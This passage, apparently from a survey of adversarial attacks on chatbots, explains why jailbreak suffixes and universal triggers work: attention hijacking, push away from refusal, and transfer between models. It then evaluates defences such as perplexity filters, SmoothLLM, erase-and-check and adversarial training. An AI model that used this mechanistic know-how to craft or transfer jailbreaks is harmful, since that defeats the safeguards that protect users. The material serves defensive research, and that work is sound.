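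Neither explanation covers the GPT-2 trigger. GPT-2 doesn't choose between labels or select an answer from a paragraph, and Wallace and colleagues describe its triggers as nonsensical.

### Triggers that resemble their target text

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues argued that universal noise works on images because the boundaries between a classifier's labels have correlated shapes in different regions, so a step in a single direction can move most images across a boundary.

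Subhash and colleagues proposed a geometric explanation of why triggers work on GPT-2. The model represents text as vectors, which tend to be close together when the texts have similar meanings. They suggest that a trigger's vector lies among the vectors of its target text. A trigger for racist text looks like gibberish to a person, but GPT-2 processes it much like a racist sentence and continues in the same way. Longer triggers would then work better because they can capture more of the target text's meaning.

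To test this, Subhash and colleagues compared ten groups of sentences. One group contained Wallace and colleagues' trigger and three versions naming other racial groups. The others included the target statements, racist text that the search hadn't used, positive sentences about racial groups, and sentences on unrelated subjects. For each sentence, they averaged GPT-2's final-layer vectors and compressed the resulting 768 numbers with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together. On average, the triggers were closest to the two groups of racist text. This held for four measures of distance and for compressed vectors with up to 250 dimensions.

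Two other triggers, a flat-Earth trigger and an anti-vaccination trigger, were close to their target texts but also to sentences that argued the opposite. This fits the mixed stances in the text that these triggers produced, but it suggests that the distances mostly reflect topic.

A simpler explanation for the distances is that the triggers contain words about their topics. A phrase that includes "earth" will probably be close to sentences about the Earth whether or not it works as a trigger. Subhash and colleagues found that most reorderings of the racist trigger's words stopped it working, but they didn't include those reorderings in the comparison, which would have made it a better test. If the reorderings were just as close to the target text as the original trigger, closeness couldn't explain the trigger's effect.

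The trigger's closeness to racist text could also be a result of its success. GPT-2 calculates the probabilities of the next token from its final layer, so any trigger that makes racist text likely should resemble racist text there, however it works. The experiments didn't test whether moving a trigger's vector changes the output, so the evidence is only correlational. Subhash and colleagues also warn that compressing the vectors may give an incomplete picture.

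They measured these distances only in GPT-2. The GPT-2 trigger also made OPT-350M, an open language model from Meta, produce racist text, and the trigger's last word attended strongly to itself in that model. They found no conclusive evidence that the classifier DistilBERT gave disproportionate attention to the trigger words.

### Control of the last positions before the reply

In each layer of a transformer, attention carries information between tokens by giving every position a sum of contributions from the tokens up to that point. In an aligned chatbot, a few fixed marker tokens separate the user's message from the reply, and the model predicts the first word of the reply from the last marker. An adversarial suffix comes just before these markers.

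Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, measured how much of the information arriving at the last marker comes from the suffix. Let Y be the total attention output there in one layer, and Y_S the part contributed by a set of tokens S. The dominance of S is

D(S) = ⟨Y_S, Y⟩ / ‖Y‖²

where the angle brackets mean the dot product. The dominance scores of all the tokens add up to 1. For example, suppose that the suffix contributes (1.8, 0.5), the harmful request (0.1, −0.3) and everything else (0.1, −0.2). The total is (2, 0), so the suffix has a dominance of 3.6/4 = 0.9 and the request only 0.05.

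Ben-Tov and colleagues worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B, a small chatbot from Google. They tested 1,200 GCG suffixes, each built for a single request, on 741 requests. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

The GCG suffixes were over 1.5 times as dominant as other additions of similar length, which included random words, irrelevant facts, style instructions and hand-written jailbreaks. In successful attacks, the model still processed the request, but very little information about it reached the position where the reply begins.

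Ben-Tov and colleagues then tested whether this route matters. They took 1,000 successful attacks and stopped the markers from receiving any information from the suffix, and almost every attack failed. When they instead blocked the route from the suffix to the reply's tokens, attacks failed only occasionally. The suffix might have worked just by making the chatbot open with "Sure", so they also ran the test with an agreeable opening already supplied. For most suffixes, blocking the route to the markers still defeated more than 60% of the attacks.

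They also tried the reverse on 300 failed attacks, replacing the attention output at the markers with the output from a successful attack on the same request. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded. But the copied output includes everything that arrives at the markers, including any contribution from the request, so this result is less specific evidence about the suffix than the blocking experiment.

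These interventions show that the route is necessary for a GCG suffix to work. The evidence that dominance makes some suffixes more universal than others is weaker, because it rests largely on a correlation. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between dominance and the share of requests on which the suffix worked was 0.55 in the layer with the strongest relationship, and it was 0.62 for 100 suffixes on Qwen 2.5. The relationship remained when Ben-Tov and colleagues looked only at attempts that the model refused, so it isn't just a side effect of compliance. The Gemma suffixes are not all independent, because they came from 300 searches and include intermediate versions from the same search.

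Dominance measures the size of a suffix's influence but not its content, and it doesn't explain why certain tokens have so much influence. Hand-written jailbreaks were less dominant, so those that succeed probably work differently. The explanation also doesn't apply directly to GPT-2, which has no such markers. The DistilBERT result doesn't contradict this explanation, because Subhash and colleagues studied a different kind of model and examined attention weights, which don't reflect the size of the vectors being passed on.

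### Movement away from refusal

Researchers have also measured what the suffix changes. A model's refusal direction is its average internal vector for harmful requests minus its average for harmless ones. Earlier work found that subtracting this direction from a model's activations makes the model refuse less, while adding the direction makes it refuse even harmless requests.

*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* defines a suffix's push as how much it reduces the dot product between the request's vector and the refusal direction. If the dot product is 8 without the suffix and 3 with it, the push is 5. The study covers 990,000 suffix-request pairs per model, excluding those that pair a suffix with its own request.

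A larger push was associated with success on all four models. When the other measured factors were average, the odds of success were about 21 times higher on Qwen 2.5 for each standard deviation of extra push, but only about three times higher on Llama 3.2. On Vicuna, the plain request's alignment with the refusal direction mattered more. Similarity in meaning between the suffix's original request and the new one explained at most about 5% of the variation on any model.

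Interventions had much smaller effects. When the researchers changed the search on Llama 3.2 to favour a larger push, the success rate rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at best, and favouring it too strongly reduced success. They also rephrased requests to change their alignment with the refusal direction. The change in alignment correlated with the change in success in the expected direction, but only weakly (−0.08 for Qwen and −0.18 for Llama 3.2). Push is a good indicator of success, but there is little evidence that increasing it makes a suffix much more effective.

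Push and dominance may measure the same process. If little information about the harmful request reaches the last marker, the vector there should look less like one from a harmful request. Ben-Tov and colleagues suggest this connection but leave the details to future work.

### Shared representations

Triggers might transfer because different models represent text in similar ways. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) argues that a jailbreak is more likely to transfer if it is strong and if the two models' internal representations are similar. In its experiments, training a source model to imitate a target's harmless replies made jailbreaks transfer better. But imitation changes a model's behaviour as well as its representations, so the experiments don't show which change was responsible.

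Wertheizer and colleagues compared models using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two models treat the same pairs of prompts as similar. Among models from the same family, the rank correlation between CKA and the success of transferred GCG attacks was +0.91. Among models from different families, it was −0.34, so attacks tended to transfer somewhat less between more similar models. Three other measures of similarity showed the same reversal.

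Wertheizer and colleagues emphasise the positive result and conclude that shared representations govern transfer. The negative result is a serious problem for that conclusion, because an attack on a commercial chatbot usually has to transfer from one model family to another. The researchers also excluded outlying models from these correlations.

Wertheizer and colleagues' defence trains a model to represent harmful requests differently from another model. It almost eliminated transferred attacks on Mistral. But the attacks disappeared completely when the researchers removed the part of the training that reduces similarity and kept the rest, which includes a push towards refusal. The similarity between the models' representations of harmful requests, measured by CKA, was then 0.58, compared with 0.28 under the full defence. Reducing similarity was therefore not necessary to stop the transfer.

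Similar models also don't necessarily have interchangeable internal vectors. In experiments with image classifiers, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) found that changes to the input image could transfer between models, but changes made directly to one model's internal vectors hardly transferred. Two models can represent the same inputs as similar while encoding them in different coordinates. This may be one reason the image jailbreaks described earlier failed to transfer, since a vision-language model converts a picture into internal vectors before its language model processes it.

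### Success on one model and failure on its sibling

The racist trigger worked about equally well on two sizes of GPT-2, but triggers built on Llama 2 7B failed on Llama 2 13B. Any explanation of transfer has to account for both results.

| Explanation | Evidence from interventions | Prediction for a sibling model |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset artifacts | High-PMI words work as triggers | Transfer, if the training data is the same |
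| Closeness to target text | None | Transfer, if the sibling also places the trigger near that text |
| Dominance at the last positions | Blocking the route defeats the attack | Depends on the suffix's dominance in the sibling |
| Push away from refusal | Small effects | Depends on the push in the sibling |
| Shared representations | Doesn't isolate similarity as the cause | Transfer, if the models are similar |

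Dataset artifacts and shared representations fit the GPT-2 result but not the Llama 2 result, unless the two Llama models differ more than their common origin suggests. Similarity alone also can't explain why suffixes transferred better from Llama 3.2 to Qwen than the other way around, because two models are equally similar in both directions.

The strength of the trigger could explain both results. A suffix might affect both sizes of Llama 2 in the same way, but be only just strong enough to overcome the smaller model's refusals. The larger model would then resist it even if the two models had very similar representations. Measuring the suffix's push and dominance in both models would test this.

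Dominance and push can account for an attack's success on one model and failure on another because researchers measure them separately in each model. This makes the explanations hard to refute unless researchers take the measurements first and test whether they predict which attacks will work. So far, push has significantly predicted transfer from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, but not from Qwen to Llama 3.2, where very few attacks succeeded. Measuring push also requires white-box access to the target, so an attacker can't use it to predict whether a suffix will work on a commercial chatbot.

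## Defences that act while the system is in use

An operator can protect a chatbot without retraining the model by adding steps before and after it runs. A program can inspect or alter the user's message before it reaches the model, or inspect the reply before it reaches the user. Most of these steps don't require access to the model's parameters, so a company that rents someone else's model can use them too.

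### Changing the subject or masking a word

In 2020, Jing Xu and other researchers proposed running a toxicity classifier on every draft reply. If the classifier flags a draft as toxic, the chatbot discards it and suggests a new topic at random. The version that Mehrabi and colleagues tested picks from 1,087 safe topics. Because the suggestion is harmless, the defence fails only when the classifier misses a toxic draft. But whenever the classifier flags a draft, even wrongly, the change of topic disrupts the conversation.

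Mehrabi and colleagues wanted the chatbot to stay on the subject. Their defence works as follows:

1. The classifier Toxic-bert checks the draft reply. If it finds nothing toxic, the chatbot sends the draft.
2. Otherwise, an explanation program finds the token in the draft that did most to make Toxic-bert call it toxic.
3. A second explanation program finds the token in the user's message that did most to produce that token.
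4. The defence masks the user's token, the chatbot writes a new reply, and the process starts again.

If a user writes "Only an idiot would grow tomatoes" and the chatbot drafts the reply "You're the idiot", the defence might trace the insult back to the user's "idiot", mask that word, and have the chatbot respond to the rest of the sentence. Masking one token was enough for every attack except UAT-LM, where about 10% of cases needed two or three.

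Both defences stopped 100% of toxic replies, as measured by Toxic-bert. This result is almost automatic for the masking defence, which repeats until Toxic-bert classifies the reply as non-toxic. For that defence, the 100% figure shows that the process always finished, but the replies may still have been harmful.

Mehrabi and colleagues also wrote their own attacks on DialoGPT. These produced a toxic reply about 10% of the time, and one pass of the defence reduced toxic replies by 70%. The defence therefore works against human-written attacks as well as machine-made triggers, but the 70% figure is probably based on few cases. In 100 attempts, toxic replies would fall from about ten to three.

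A larger test used 100,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection known to make language models produce toxic text. One pass of the defence reduced GPT-2's toxic continuations by 81% as measured by Toxic-bert, 31% by Perspective and 23% by the Safety classifier.

To see how such a spread can arise, suppose Toxic-bert flags 100 texts and Perspective flags the same 100 plus another 150. If the defence fixes 80 of the first 100, the number of toxic texts falls by 80% as measured by Toxic-bert but by only 32% as measured by Perspective, because the defence never acted on the other 150. This explanation fits Mehrabi and colleagues' finding that Toxic-bert was the least sensitive of the three classifiers. Many rewritten texts may also have passed Toxic-bert but not the others. In either case, the 81% partly measures how well the defence gets texts past its own classifier. Perspective agreed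 most closely with people, so 31% is a better estimate of the improvement a reader would notice.

Crowd workers rated 27 conversations for each defence. They gave the masking defence the highest scores for fluency and relevance, and mostly rated its relevance as moderate to good. They rated the relevance of the topic-change defence as poor, which is to be expected because it deliberately changes the subject.

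Mehrabi and colleagues concede that masking may fail when no single token makes a reply toxic. This is a serious limitation for aligned chatbots, because instructions for a crime may contain no offensive words. The explanation programs also need access to the chatbot's internals, or to a similar model as a substitute.

Si and colleagues tested three defences against ToxicBuddy's polite provocations. The most effective was a safety filter:

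| Chatbot | Success rate without the filter | Success rate with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot, medium | 3.3% | 0.5% |
| BlenderBot, large | 6.7% | 1.2% |
| DialoGPT | 8.3% | 3.8% |

The filter also made the chatbots much less useful. The other two defences changed the model itself. One trained a new model to imitate the old one, and the other used SaFeRDialogues, a collection of conversations in which speakers respond gracefully to criticism of an offensive remark. Both kept the chatbots useful but stopped only some of the attacks.

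### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter rejects any message whose perplexity is above a threshold. It relies on attacks looking more like gibberish than ordinary messages do. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used GPT-2 to score about 1,400 messages from GCG and 175,000 ordinary prompts. Nearly 90% of the GCG messages scored above 1,000, which was the best single threshold by a measure that penalises missed attacks more than false alarms.

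The table applies that threshold, and a stricter one of 100, to Mehrabi and colleagues' attacks and to three sentences from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024). All values come from GPT-2, and those for the attacks and the chatbot conversation are rough averages.

| Text | Perplexity | Threshold of 1,000 | Threshold of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT conversation, no attack | 39 | Passes | Passes |
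| "This film is good" | 137 | Passes | Blocked |
| UTSC-1 attack | 160 | Passes | Blocked |
| "This film is bad" | 237 | Passes | Blocked |
| "This film is goodd" | 1,045 | Blocked | Blocked |
| UAT-LM attack | 10,000 | Blocked | Blocked |
| UAT attack | 10 million | Blocked | Blocked |

The higher threshold stops both kinds of gibberish but lets UTSC-1 through, and it also blocks an honest user's message with one extra letter. The lower threshold stops UTSC-1 but blocks all three remarks about the film. A threshold of 150 would accept the praise but block the criticism.

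Alon and Kamfonas found high perplexity scores among harmless messages that contained code, mathematics, misspellings, unusual symbols or languages other than English. GPT-2 also gave no perplexity score for some one-word messages, such as "yes" and "thanks", which make sense only as part of a conversation. Scoring each message together with the preceding turns might help.

GCG messages are long because they contain a complete request plus a suffix, while many harmless messages with very high perplexity are short. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on both perplexity and length. It caught 355 of 359 GCG attacks in the test set but none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks, which had the low perplexity of ordinary prose.

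Researchers disagree about how often perplexity filters reject honest messages. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) calls the rate low, but Alon and Kamfonas consider it a significant problem for a plain threshold. Yet their own scores imply that a threshold of 1,000 flagged under 1% of honest test prompts, and that the two-feature classifier flagged only about one in 26,000. Those prompts were mostly instructions and passages from existing datasets, and only 4% of the whole collection was messages people had sent to GPT-4.

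Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) got much worse results on ordinary prompts in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain request in AdvBench, the collection of harmful requests that Zou and colleagues had used. The filter therefore lets all of these plain requests through, and the chatbot has to refuse them. It caught at least 99% of GCG attacks on each of five models but also flagged an average of 6.3% of ordinary instructions.

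Jain and colleagues also tested a version of the perplexity filter that splits the message into windows of ten tokens and flags it if any window scores too high. This prevents an attacker from hiding gibberish in a long, fluent message. Suppose 80 fluent tokens have a loss of 3 each and 20 junk tokens have a loss of 9. The average loss is 4.2, which gives a perplexity of only 67, but a window containing only junk tokens has a perplexity of about 8,100. The windowed filter caught every GCG attack, but it also flagged an average of 8.9% of ordinary instructions, from 2.5% on ChatGLM to 16% on Guanaco. They considered it unacceptable to reject so many honest messages.

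An operator can't copy a perplexity threshold from one model to another. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that perplexities from different language models aren't comparable.

Fluent attacks are harder to detect because their overall perplexity can match that of honest text. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, look for a lasting change within the message instead. They measure entropy, the model's uncertainty about each next token, and compare it with the values for the system prompt. Their detector uses a method called CUSUM, which keeps a running total S:

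S ← max(0, S + z − a)

Here z is the standardized entropy at the current token and a is a small allowance. Suppose a is 0.5 and the alarm goes off when S reaches 3. A single spike with z = 3 raises S from 0 to 2.5, and S then falls by 0.5 with each ordinary token (z = 0). Six tokens in a row with z = 1 raise S from 0 to 3 and set off the alarm. A harmless message that switches from prose to code might also set it off.

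### Rewriting the message

A trigger depends on its exact tokens, so an operator can try to break it by rewording every message. Jain and colleagues had GPT-3.5 paraphrase each message, then gave the chatbots only the paraphrase. The table compares the results with how often each chatbot complied with the same harmful requests without a suffix.

| Chatbot | GCG attack | GCG attack, paraphrased | Plain request |
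|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing removed almost all of the suffix's effect, leaving a ΔASR of at most 2 percentage points. Alpaca's attack success rate was still 88% because the model complied with nearly every harmful request even without the suffix. Its rate fell slightly because GPT-3.5 sometimes refused to paraphrase a request, and Alpaca then received the refusal instead.

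Paraphrasing prompts lowered the quality scores of answers to honest users by about 10%, and by 15% for Guanaco. Sometimes GPT-3.5 answered the question instead of paraphrasing it, and Vicuna, which received that answer as its prompt, thanked the user for the information.

Jain and colleagues also tried a milder defence that keeps the wording but splits it into smaller tokens, so that "studying" might become "study" and "ing". This cut the attack's success from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco, but it didn't help Falcon. It also raised Vicuna's compliance with harmful requests with no attack added from 6% to 11%, perhaps because the model had learned to refuse text split in the usual way.

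### SmoothLLM: random changes and a vote

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, exploit the fact that GCG suffixes often stop working when a few characters change. SmoothLLM makes N copies of the message and randomly alters q% of the characters in each. It may insert new characters, replace scattered ones, or replace a continuous patch. The chatbot answers every copy Q₁ … Q_N, and a judge JB gives each reply a 1 if it is harmful and a 0 if it isn't. The vote is

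V = 1 if (1/N) Σⱼ JB(LLM(Qⱼ)) > γ, and 0 otherwise

where γ is normally one half. The system then picks at random one of the replies that agree with the vote. If most replies are harmful, it therefore sends a harmful one.

Without a defence, GCG succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and about half of those to Llama 2. SmoothLLM reduced both rates to below 1% when it used more than six copies of the prompt and replaced characters at scattered positions in each. It was less effective against PAIR, an attack in which a language model writes readable jailbreaks. It halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, though it reduced the rate on GPT-3.5 by a factor of 29.

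With two copies and 10% of characters changed, GCG still succeeded against SmoothLLM on 14% to 40% of requests to Vicuna. This is puzzling because Robey and colleagues report that changing 10% of a suffix's characters is enough to cut GCG's success rate below 1%. Using two copies should be even safer, since SmoothLLM then sends a harmful reply only if both copies produce one. One possible reason is that SmoothLLM changes characters in the request as well as the suffix. When the changes were heavy, the chatbot often replied that the message made no sense, and Robey and colleagues note that their judge can misclassify such replies as successful attacks.

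SmoothLLM comes with a mathematical guarantee, which depends on an assumption about the attack. A suffix is k-unstable if the attack fails whenever at least k of its characters change and succeeds whenever fewer do. From k, q and the lengths of the message and suffix, Robey and colleagues calculate α, the probability that one altered copy gets a harmless reply. The probability that the whole system sends a harmless reply is then

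Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)^(N−t), summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N

Voting helps only if most altered copies produce harmless replies. With ten copies, an α of 0.9 gives a 99.99% chance of a harmless reply, and an α of 0.6 gives 83%. An α of 0.4 gives 37%, slightly lower than the 40% chance with a single altered copy.

The formula is correct for k-unstable suffixes, but a real suffix may not be k-unstable. Robey and colleagues' tests show that random changes usually break GCG suffixes, whereas k-instability requires every sufficiently large change to do so. An attacker could also look for a suffix that survives more changes. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) proposes a probabilistic guarantee for SmoothLLM in response to this kind of problem.

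SmoothLLM generates N replies to every message, including harmless ones, and it makes the answers worse. With 20 copies of each message and 5% of characters altered, Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%, and Vicuna's fell from 77.4% to 71.9%. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) argues that this is a poor trade-off and instead alters messages in ways meant to preserve their meaning.

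Robey and colleagues suggest a variant that avoids the loss of quality by sending the reply to the original message when the vote finds the replies to the altered copies harmless. As written, this rule would undo the defence, because if the chatbot refused every altered copy of an attack, the vote would find those refusals harmless and the system would send its reply to the unaltered attack. The reported results make more sense if the experiment did the opposite, sending a refusal when the copies drew refusals and the reply to the original message when they didn't.

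*Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) describes a defence that leaves the text unchanged and adds random noise to the embeddings of several copies of the message. A vote across the copies chooses each token at the start of the reply. If the reply begins as a refusal, it will probably continue as one. The defence requires access to the embeddings, which a company renting a model usually doesn't have.

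### Erase-and-check

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, offer a guarantee that doesn't depend on how fragile the suffix is. Their method, erase-and-check, runs a safety filter on the whole message, then on the message without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to d tokens. If the filter labels any version harmful, the system rejects the message.

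If the harmful request is P and the attacker adds a suffix α of at most d tokens, one of the shortened versions is exactly P. The guarantee follows directly. For requests drawn from any collection H,

E_{P∼H} [erase-and-check(P + α)] ≥ E_{P∼H} [filter(P)], for every α of at most d tokens

where 1 means harmful and 0 means safe. In words, erase-and-check catches at least as large a share of the attacked requests as the filter catches of the plain ones. This holds for every suffix of up to d tokens, including ones from attacks that nobody has invented yet.

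Erase-and-check's guarantee depends on how well its filter recognises harmful requests. Kumar and colleagues report that the method is certain to catch 92% of harmful requests with Llama 2 as the filter, and 100% with a fine-tuned DistilBERT. They measured both figures on plain requests, without running any attack. The 100% comes from 120 AdvBench requests, after DistilBERT was trained and tuned on the other 400. Even if future requests resembled these, a perfect score on 120 would be consistent with a miss rate of about 2.5%. The filter might do much worse on other kinds of harmful request, and the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who rewrites the request itself.

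Covering a 20-token suffix takes at most 21 checks, one for the whole message and one for each of the 20 shortened versions. Checking stops as soon as the filter finds something harmful, so an attack may take fewer. A harmless message normally takes all 21.

The number of checks rises quickly if the attacker can put tokens elsewhere. The table assumes a message of 50 tokens in total.

| What the attacker may add | Maximum number of checks |
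|---|---|
| A suffix of up to 20 tokens | 21 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens, anywhere | 811 |
| Up to 3 tokens, scattered anywhere | 20,876 |

In Kumar and colleagues' tests on safe prompts, protecting against six scattered tokens took an average of 28 seconds per prompt, even with the faster DistilBERT filter.

Each check also adds a chance of a false alarm. "How do I kill a process?" is an ordinary computing question, but erasing the end leaves "How do I kill a". Kumar and colleagues reduced this problem by including shortened safe messages in DistilBERT's training data. With a limit of 20 tokens, erase-and-check accepted about 98% of safe prompts with DistilBERT and 97% with Llama 2. ChatGPT wrote those prompts, so the rate for real users could differ.

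Kumar and colleagues also tried checking only a random 30% of the shortened versions. This method gives up the guarantee, but it still caught more than 90% of the attacks they built with GCG to fool DistilBERT. Without erasing, DistilBERT missed every attack with a 20-token suffix. A random 30% sample has only a 30% chance of including the exact original request, so removing part of the suffix must often have been enough to detect the attack. This supports Robey and colleagues' finding that GCG suffixes are fragile.

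### Honeypots for universal triggers

DARCY, a defence from 2021, detects universal-trigger attacks on text classifiers. The defender trains the classifier to have deliberate weaknesses, called honeypots or trapdoors. An attacker's gradient-guided search is likely to find one of these before it finds a natural trigger, and a detector then recognises inputs that use it.

DARCY works only if the attacker searches the protected model for triggers. There is no reason to expect a trigger built on another model, or a jailbreak written by a person, to resemble the decoys. Planting the decoys also requires training, so an operator can't add DARCY to a rented model, even though detection happens while the system is running.

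### False refusals and computing cost

A separate classifier can also check messages or replies directly. *Foundational Challenges* considers checking replies a very strong baseline defence if there is a good way to recognise harmful ones. This check applies to the chatbot's reply, so it doesn't matter how strange or fluent the attack was. But the user has to wait for the check, unless the system displays text that it may later have to withdraw.

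*Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* notes that most smoothing defences for chatbots, though not SmoothLLM, need a second language model to judge replies or paraphrase messages. This requires much more computation. The operator may also have to defend the second model, because attackers can target it too. GCG, for example, reduced DistilBERT's detection rate to zero with only 12 added tokens.

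If attacks are rare, most of the messages that even an accurate classifier blocks will be honest. Suppose a chatbot receives a million messages a day, of which 1,000 are attacks, and a classifier catches 95% of the attacks but wrongly flags 1% of the other messages. It blocks 950 attacks and 9,990 honest messages, so about 91% of the messages it blocks are honest. With the 8.9% error rate of Jain and colleagues' windowed filter, it would block about 89,000 honest messages.

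Jain and colleagues therefore suggest sending suspicious messages to another defence instead of rejecting them. This also saves computation. If a perplexity filter sends 9% of messages to a ten-copy version of SmoothLLM and the chatbot answers the rest normally, it generates an average of 1.8 replies per message instead of ten. However, a fluent attack that gets past the perplexity filter never reaches SmoothLLM.

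## Defences that change the training

A filter leaves the model unchanged, so a trigger that gets past the filter is as effective as it would be without one. Developers can instead retrain the model to make the bad reply less likely or the trigger harder to find. Retraining usually adds no computation when the chatbot answers a message, but it requires access to the model's parameters and can make ordinary replies worse.

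### Negative training

Ordinary training shows a chatbot what to say. In *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, He and Glass also showed it what not to say, using the same kinds of recurrent models and the same three collections of conversations as in their first study. The general aim is to minimise the expected rate of bad replies:

L_NEG = E_x E_{y∼P(y|x)} [ c(x, y) ]

Here x is an input, y is a reply sampled from the chatbot, and c is 1 if the pair is bad and 0 otherwise. Sampling would be hopeless for malicious replies, because even with a trigger their probability may be only a few in a billion. In practice, He and Glass took the bad replies from a list:

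1. For each malicious reply on the list, the gibbs-enum search looks for a trigger input.
2. If the trigger counts as a hit, the program adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the log-probability of the malicious reply.
3. It then makes a second adjustment to raise the log-probability of a normal reply from the training data.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the trigger no longer counts as a hit.

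Together, the two adjustments minimise

log P(y_bad | x_trigger) − λ log P(y_good | x_good)

where λ is 0.1 for Ubuntu and 1 for the other collections. The program goes through the list 20 times and searches for new triggers each time, so it doesn't just block the first trigger it finds.

In early runs, common words on the malicious list became less probable in normal conversation too. He and Glass therefore exempted seven tokens from the penalty, including "you", "i" and the end-of-reply token, so only "hate" is penalised in "i hate you".

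Training used 500 malicious replies, and testing used another 500. Some runs added 2,000 machine-made paraphrases to the training list. The table gives hit rates for any input, counting minimum hits for Ubuntu and OpenSubtitles and average hits for Switchboard. Perplexity is measured on ordinary test conversations, and lower is better.

| Collection | Malicious replies used in training | Hits, training list | Hits, test list | Perplexity |
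|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu | None | 16.4% | 12.6% | 59.5 |
| Ubuntu | 500 | 0% | 2% | 60.4 |
| Ubuntu | 2,500 | 0.04% | 0% | 62.1 |
| Switchboard | None | 27.8% | 27.6% | 42.8 |
| Switchboard | 500 | 3.8% | 13.4% | 42.9 |
| Switchboard | 2,500 | 1.3% | 2.6% | 43.5 |
| OpenSubtitles | None | 40.7% | 36.6% | 70.8 |
| OpenSubtitles | 500 | 5.8% | 12.2% | 77.9 |
| OpenSubtitles | 2,500 | 4.8% | 6% | 74.1 |

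According to the paper's text, the hit rate on the training list was below 5% for every collection, but it was 5.8% for OpenSubtitles without paraphrases. The effect carried over to the test list, but the two lists are very similar. For example, one contains "you are stupid" and the other "you are so stupid", so the experiment doesn't show whether the chatbot would also avoid a different kind of insult.

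The search was also less thorough than in 2018, with five random starts instead of ten and at most five sweeps instead of 50. He and Glass report that a larger search finds only slightly more hits. But a thorough search matters most on the retrained model, where any remaining triggers are presumably harder to find.

A hit rate can also fall a long way without much change in the chatbot's behaviour, because training on a trigger stops as soon as the reply drops below the threshold. He and Glass plotted the probabilities of individual words for OpenSubtitles and found a clear fall, but it affected almost every word of a malicious sentence, not just the offensive part. They would have preferred "i shall take my revenge" to lose probability only in its last three words, and they left open whether the method can teach a chatbot manners.

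The training made the chatbots only slightly worse at ordinary replies. Perplexity rose by about 10% in the worst case in the table and by less than 5% in the others. The ten most probable replies to ordinary messages overlapped by more than 90% before and after training. People rated replies only in a separate experiment, in which He and Glass used negative training to discourage overused replies such as "i don't know". The raters preferred the retrained chatbots, but this is weak evidence about the chatbots trained against malicious replies.

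### Training against an opponent

Developers can also train a chatbot on attacks together with the right response to them. Niu and Bansal did this with their edited messages and reported better results on both the edited and the original versions. But training on a fixed set of attacks may teach a model to handle only those attacks. Cheng and colleagues therefore let the attacker keep learning while they retrained their negotiating agent:

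min_θ max_φ [ S_attacker − S_victim ]

Cheng and colleagues alternated between updating the victim's parameters θ to reduce the attacker's lead in points and updating the attacker's parameters φ to increase it. They used the black-box agent that composes its own sentences as the attacker, then tested the retrained victim against their other attacks too.

| Attack | Attacker's lead before | Attacker's lead after |
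|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary agent) | 0.05 | −0.13 |
| Sentence reused from another dialogue | −1.19 | −2.66 |
| Attacker trained by reinforcement learning | 2.32 | −1.80 |
| Preemptive, white-box | 0.77 | −1.77 |
| Reactive, white-box | 4.95 | 4.52 |
| Combined, white-box | 5.78 | 3.98 |

The victim became more robust to every attack, including those it hadn't trained against, but the improvement was very uneven. The attack used in training lost 4.12 points of its lead, while the reactive attack lost only 0.43. Cheng and colleagues report that sentences that quickly end the negotiation became much harder to find, but the reactive attack depends on such sentences and lost little, so the search evidently still found plenty.

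The attacker had to accept whatever the victim left, so a victim could improve its score by claiming more. That would normally cause more negotiations to fail, but after training against the attacker, the agent reached agreement with an ordinary agent 92% of the time, up from 76%, and both sides scored higher.

People can also write the attacks. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), Emily Dinan and other researchers had crowd workers write offensive messages that a classifier would miss, then retrained the classifier on those messages and repeated the process. Jing Xu and other researchers later applied the idea to whole conversations in the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset, for which workers tried to draw unsafe replies from chatbots. People think of provocations that a gradient search would miss, but they are unlikely to type anything like a GCG suffix. Robustness carried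 over unevenly between Cheng and colleagues' attacks, so training on one kind of input may not protect against the other.

### AnchorRep and the model's internal vectors

More recent defences for aligned chatbots, including Circuit Breakers, RepBend, RMU and CRL, change the vectors that the model computes for harmful requests and try to keep those for harmless requests unchanged. Wertheizer and colleagues designed another such method, AnchorRep, to stop attacks from transferring between models.

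AnchorRep adds a small set of trainable parameters, called a LoRA adapter, to a model and leaves the original parameters fixed. Training minimises

L = γ L_CKA + α L_refusal + β L_coherency + ε L_KL + δ L_LM

Training lowers the first term, the CKA similarity between the model's vectors and those of a second, frozen model called the anchor. The refusal term pulls the vectors for harmful requests towards the refusal direction. The coherency term keeps all vectors near their original values, with five times as much weight on harmless prompts. The KL term keeps the model's next-token probabilities on harmless prompts close to the original. If a model refuses too rarely, an optional last term trains it to reproduce sample refusals.

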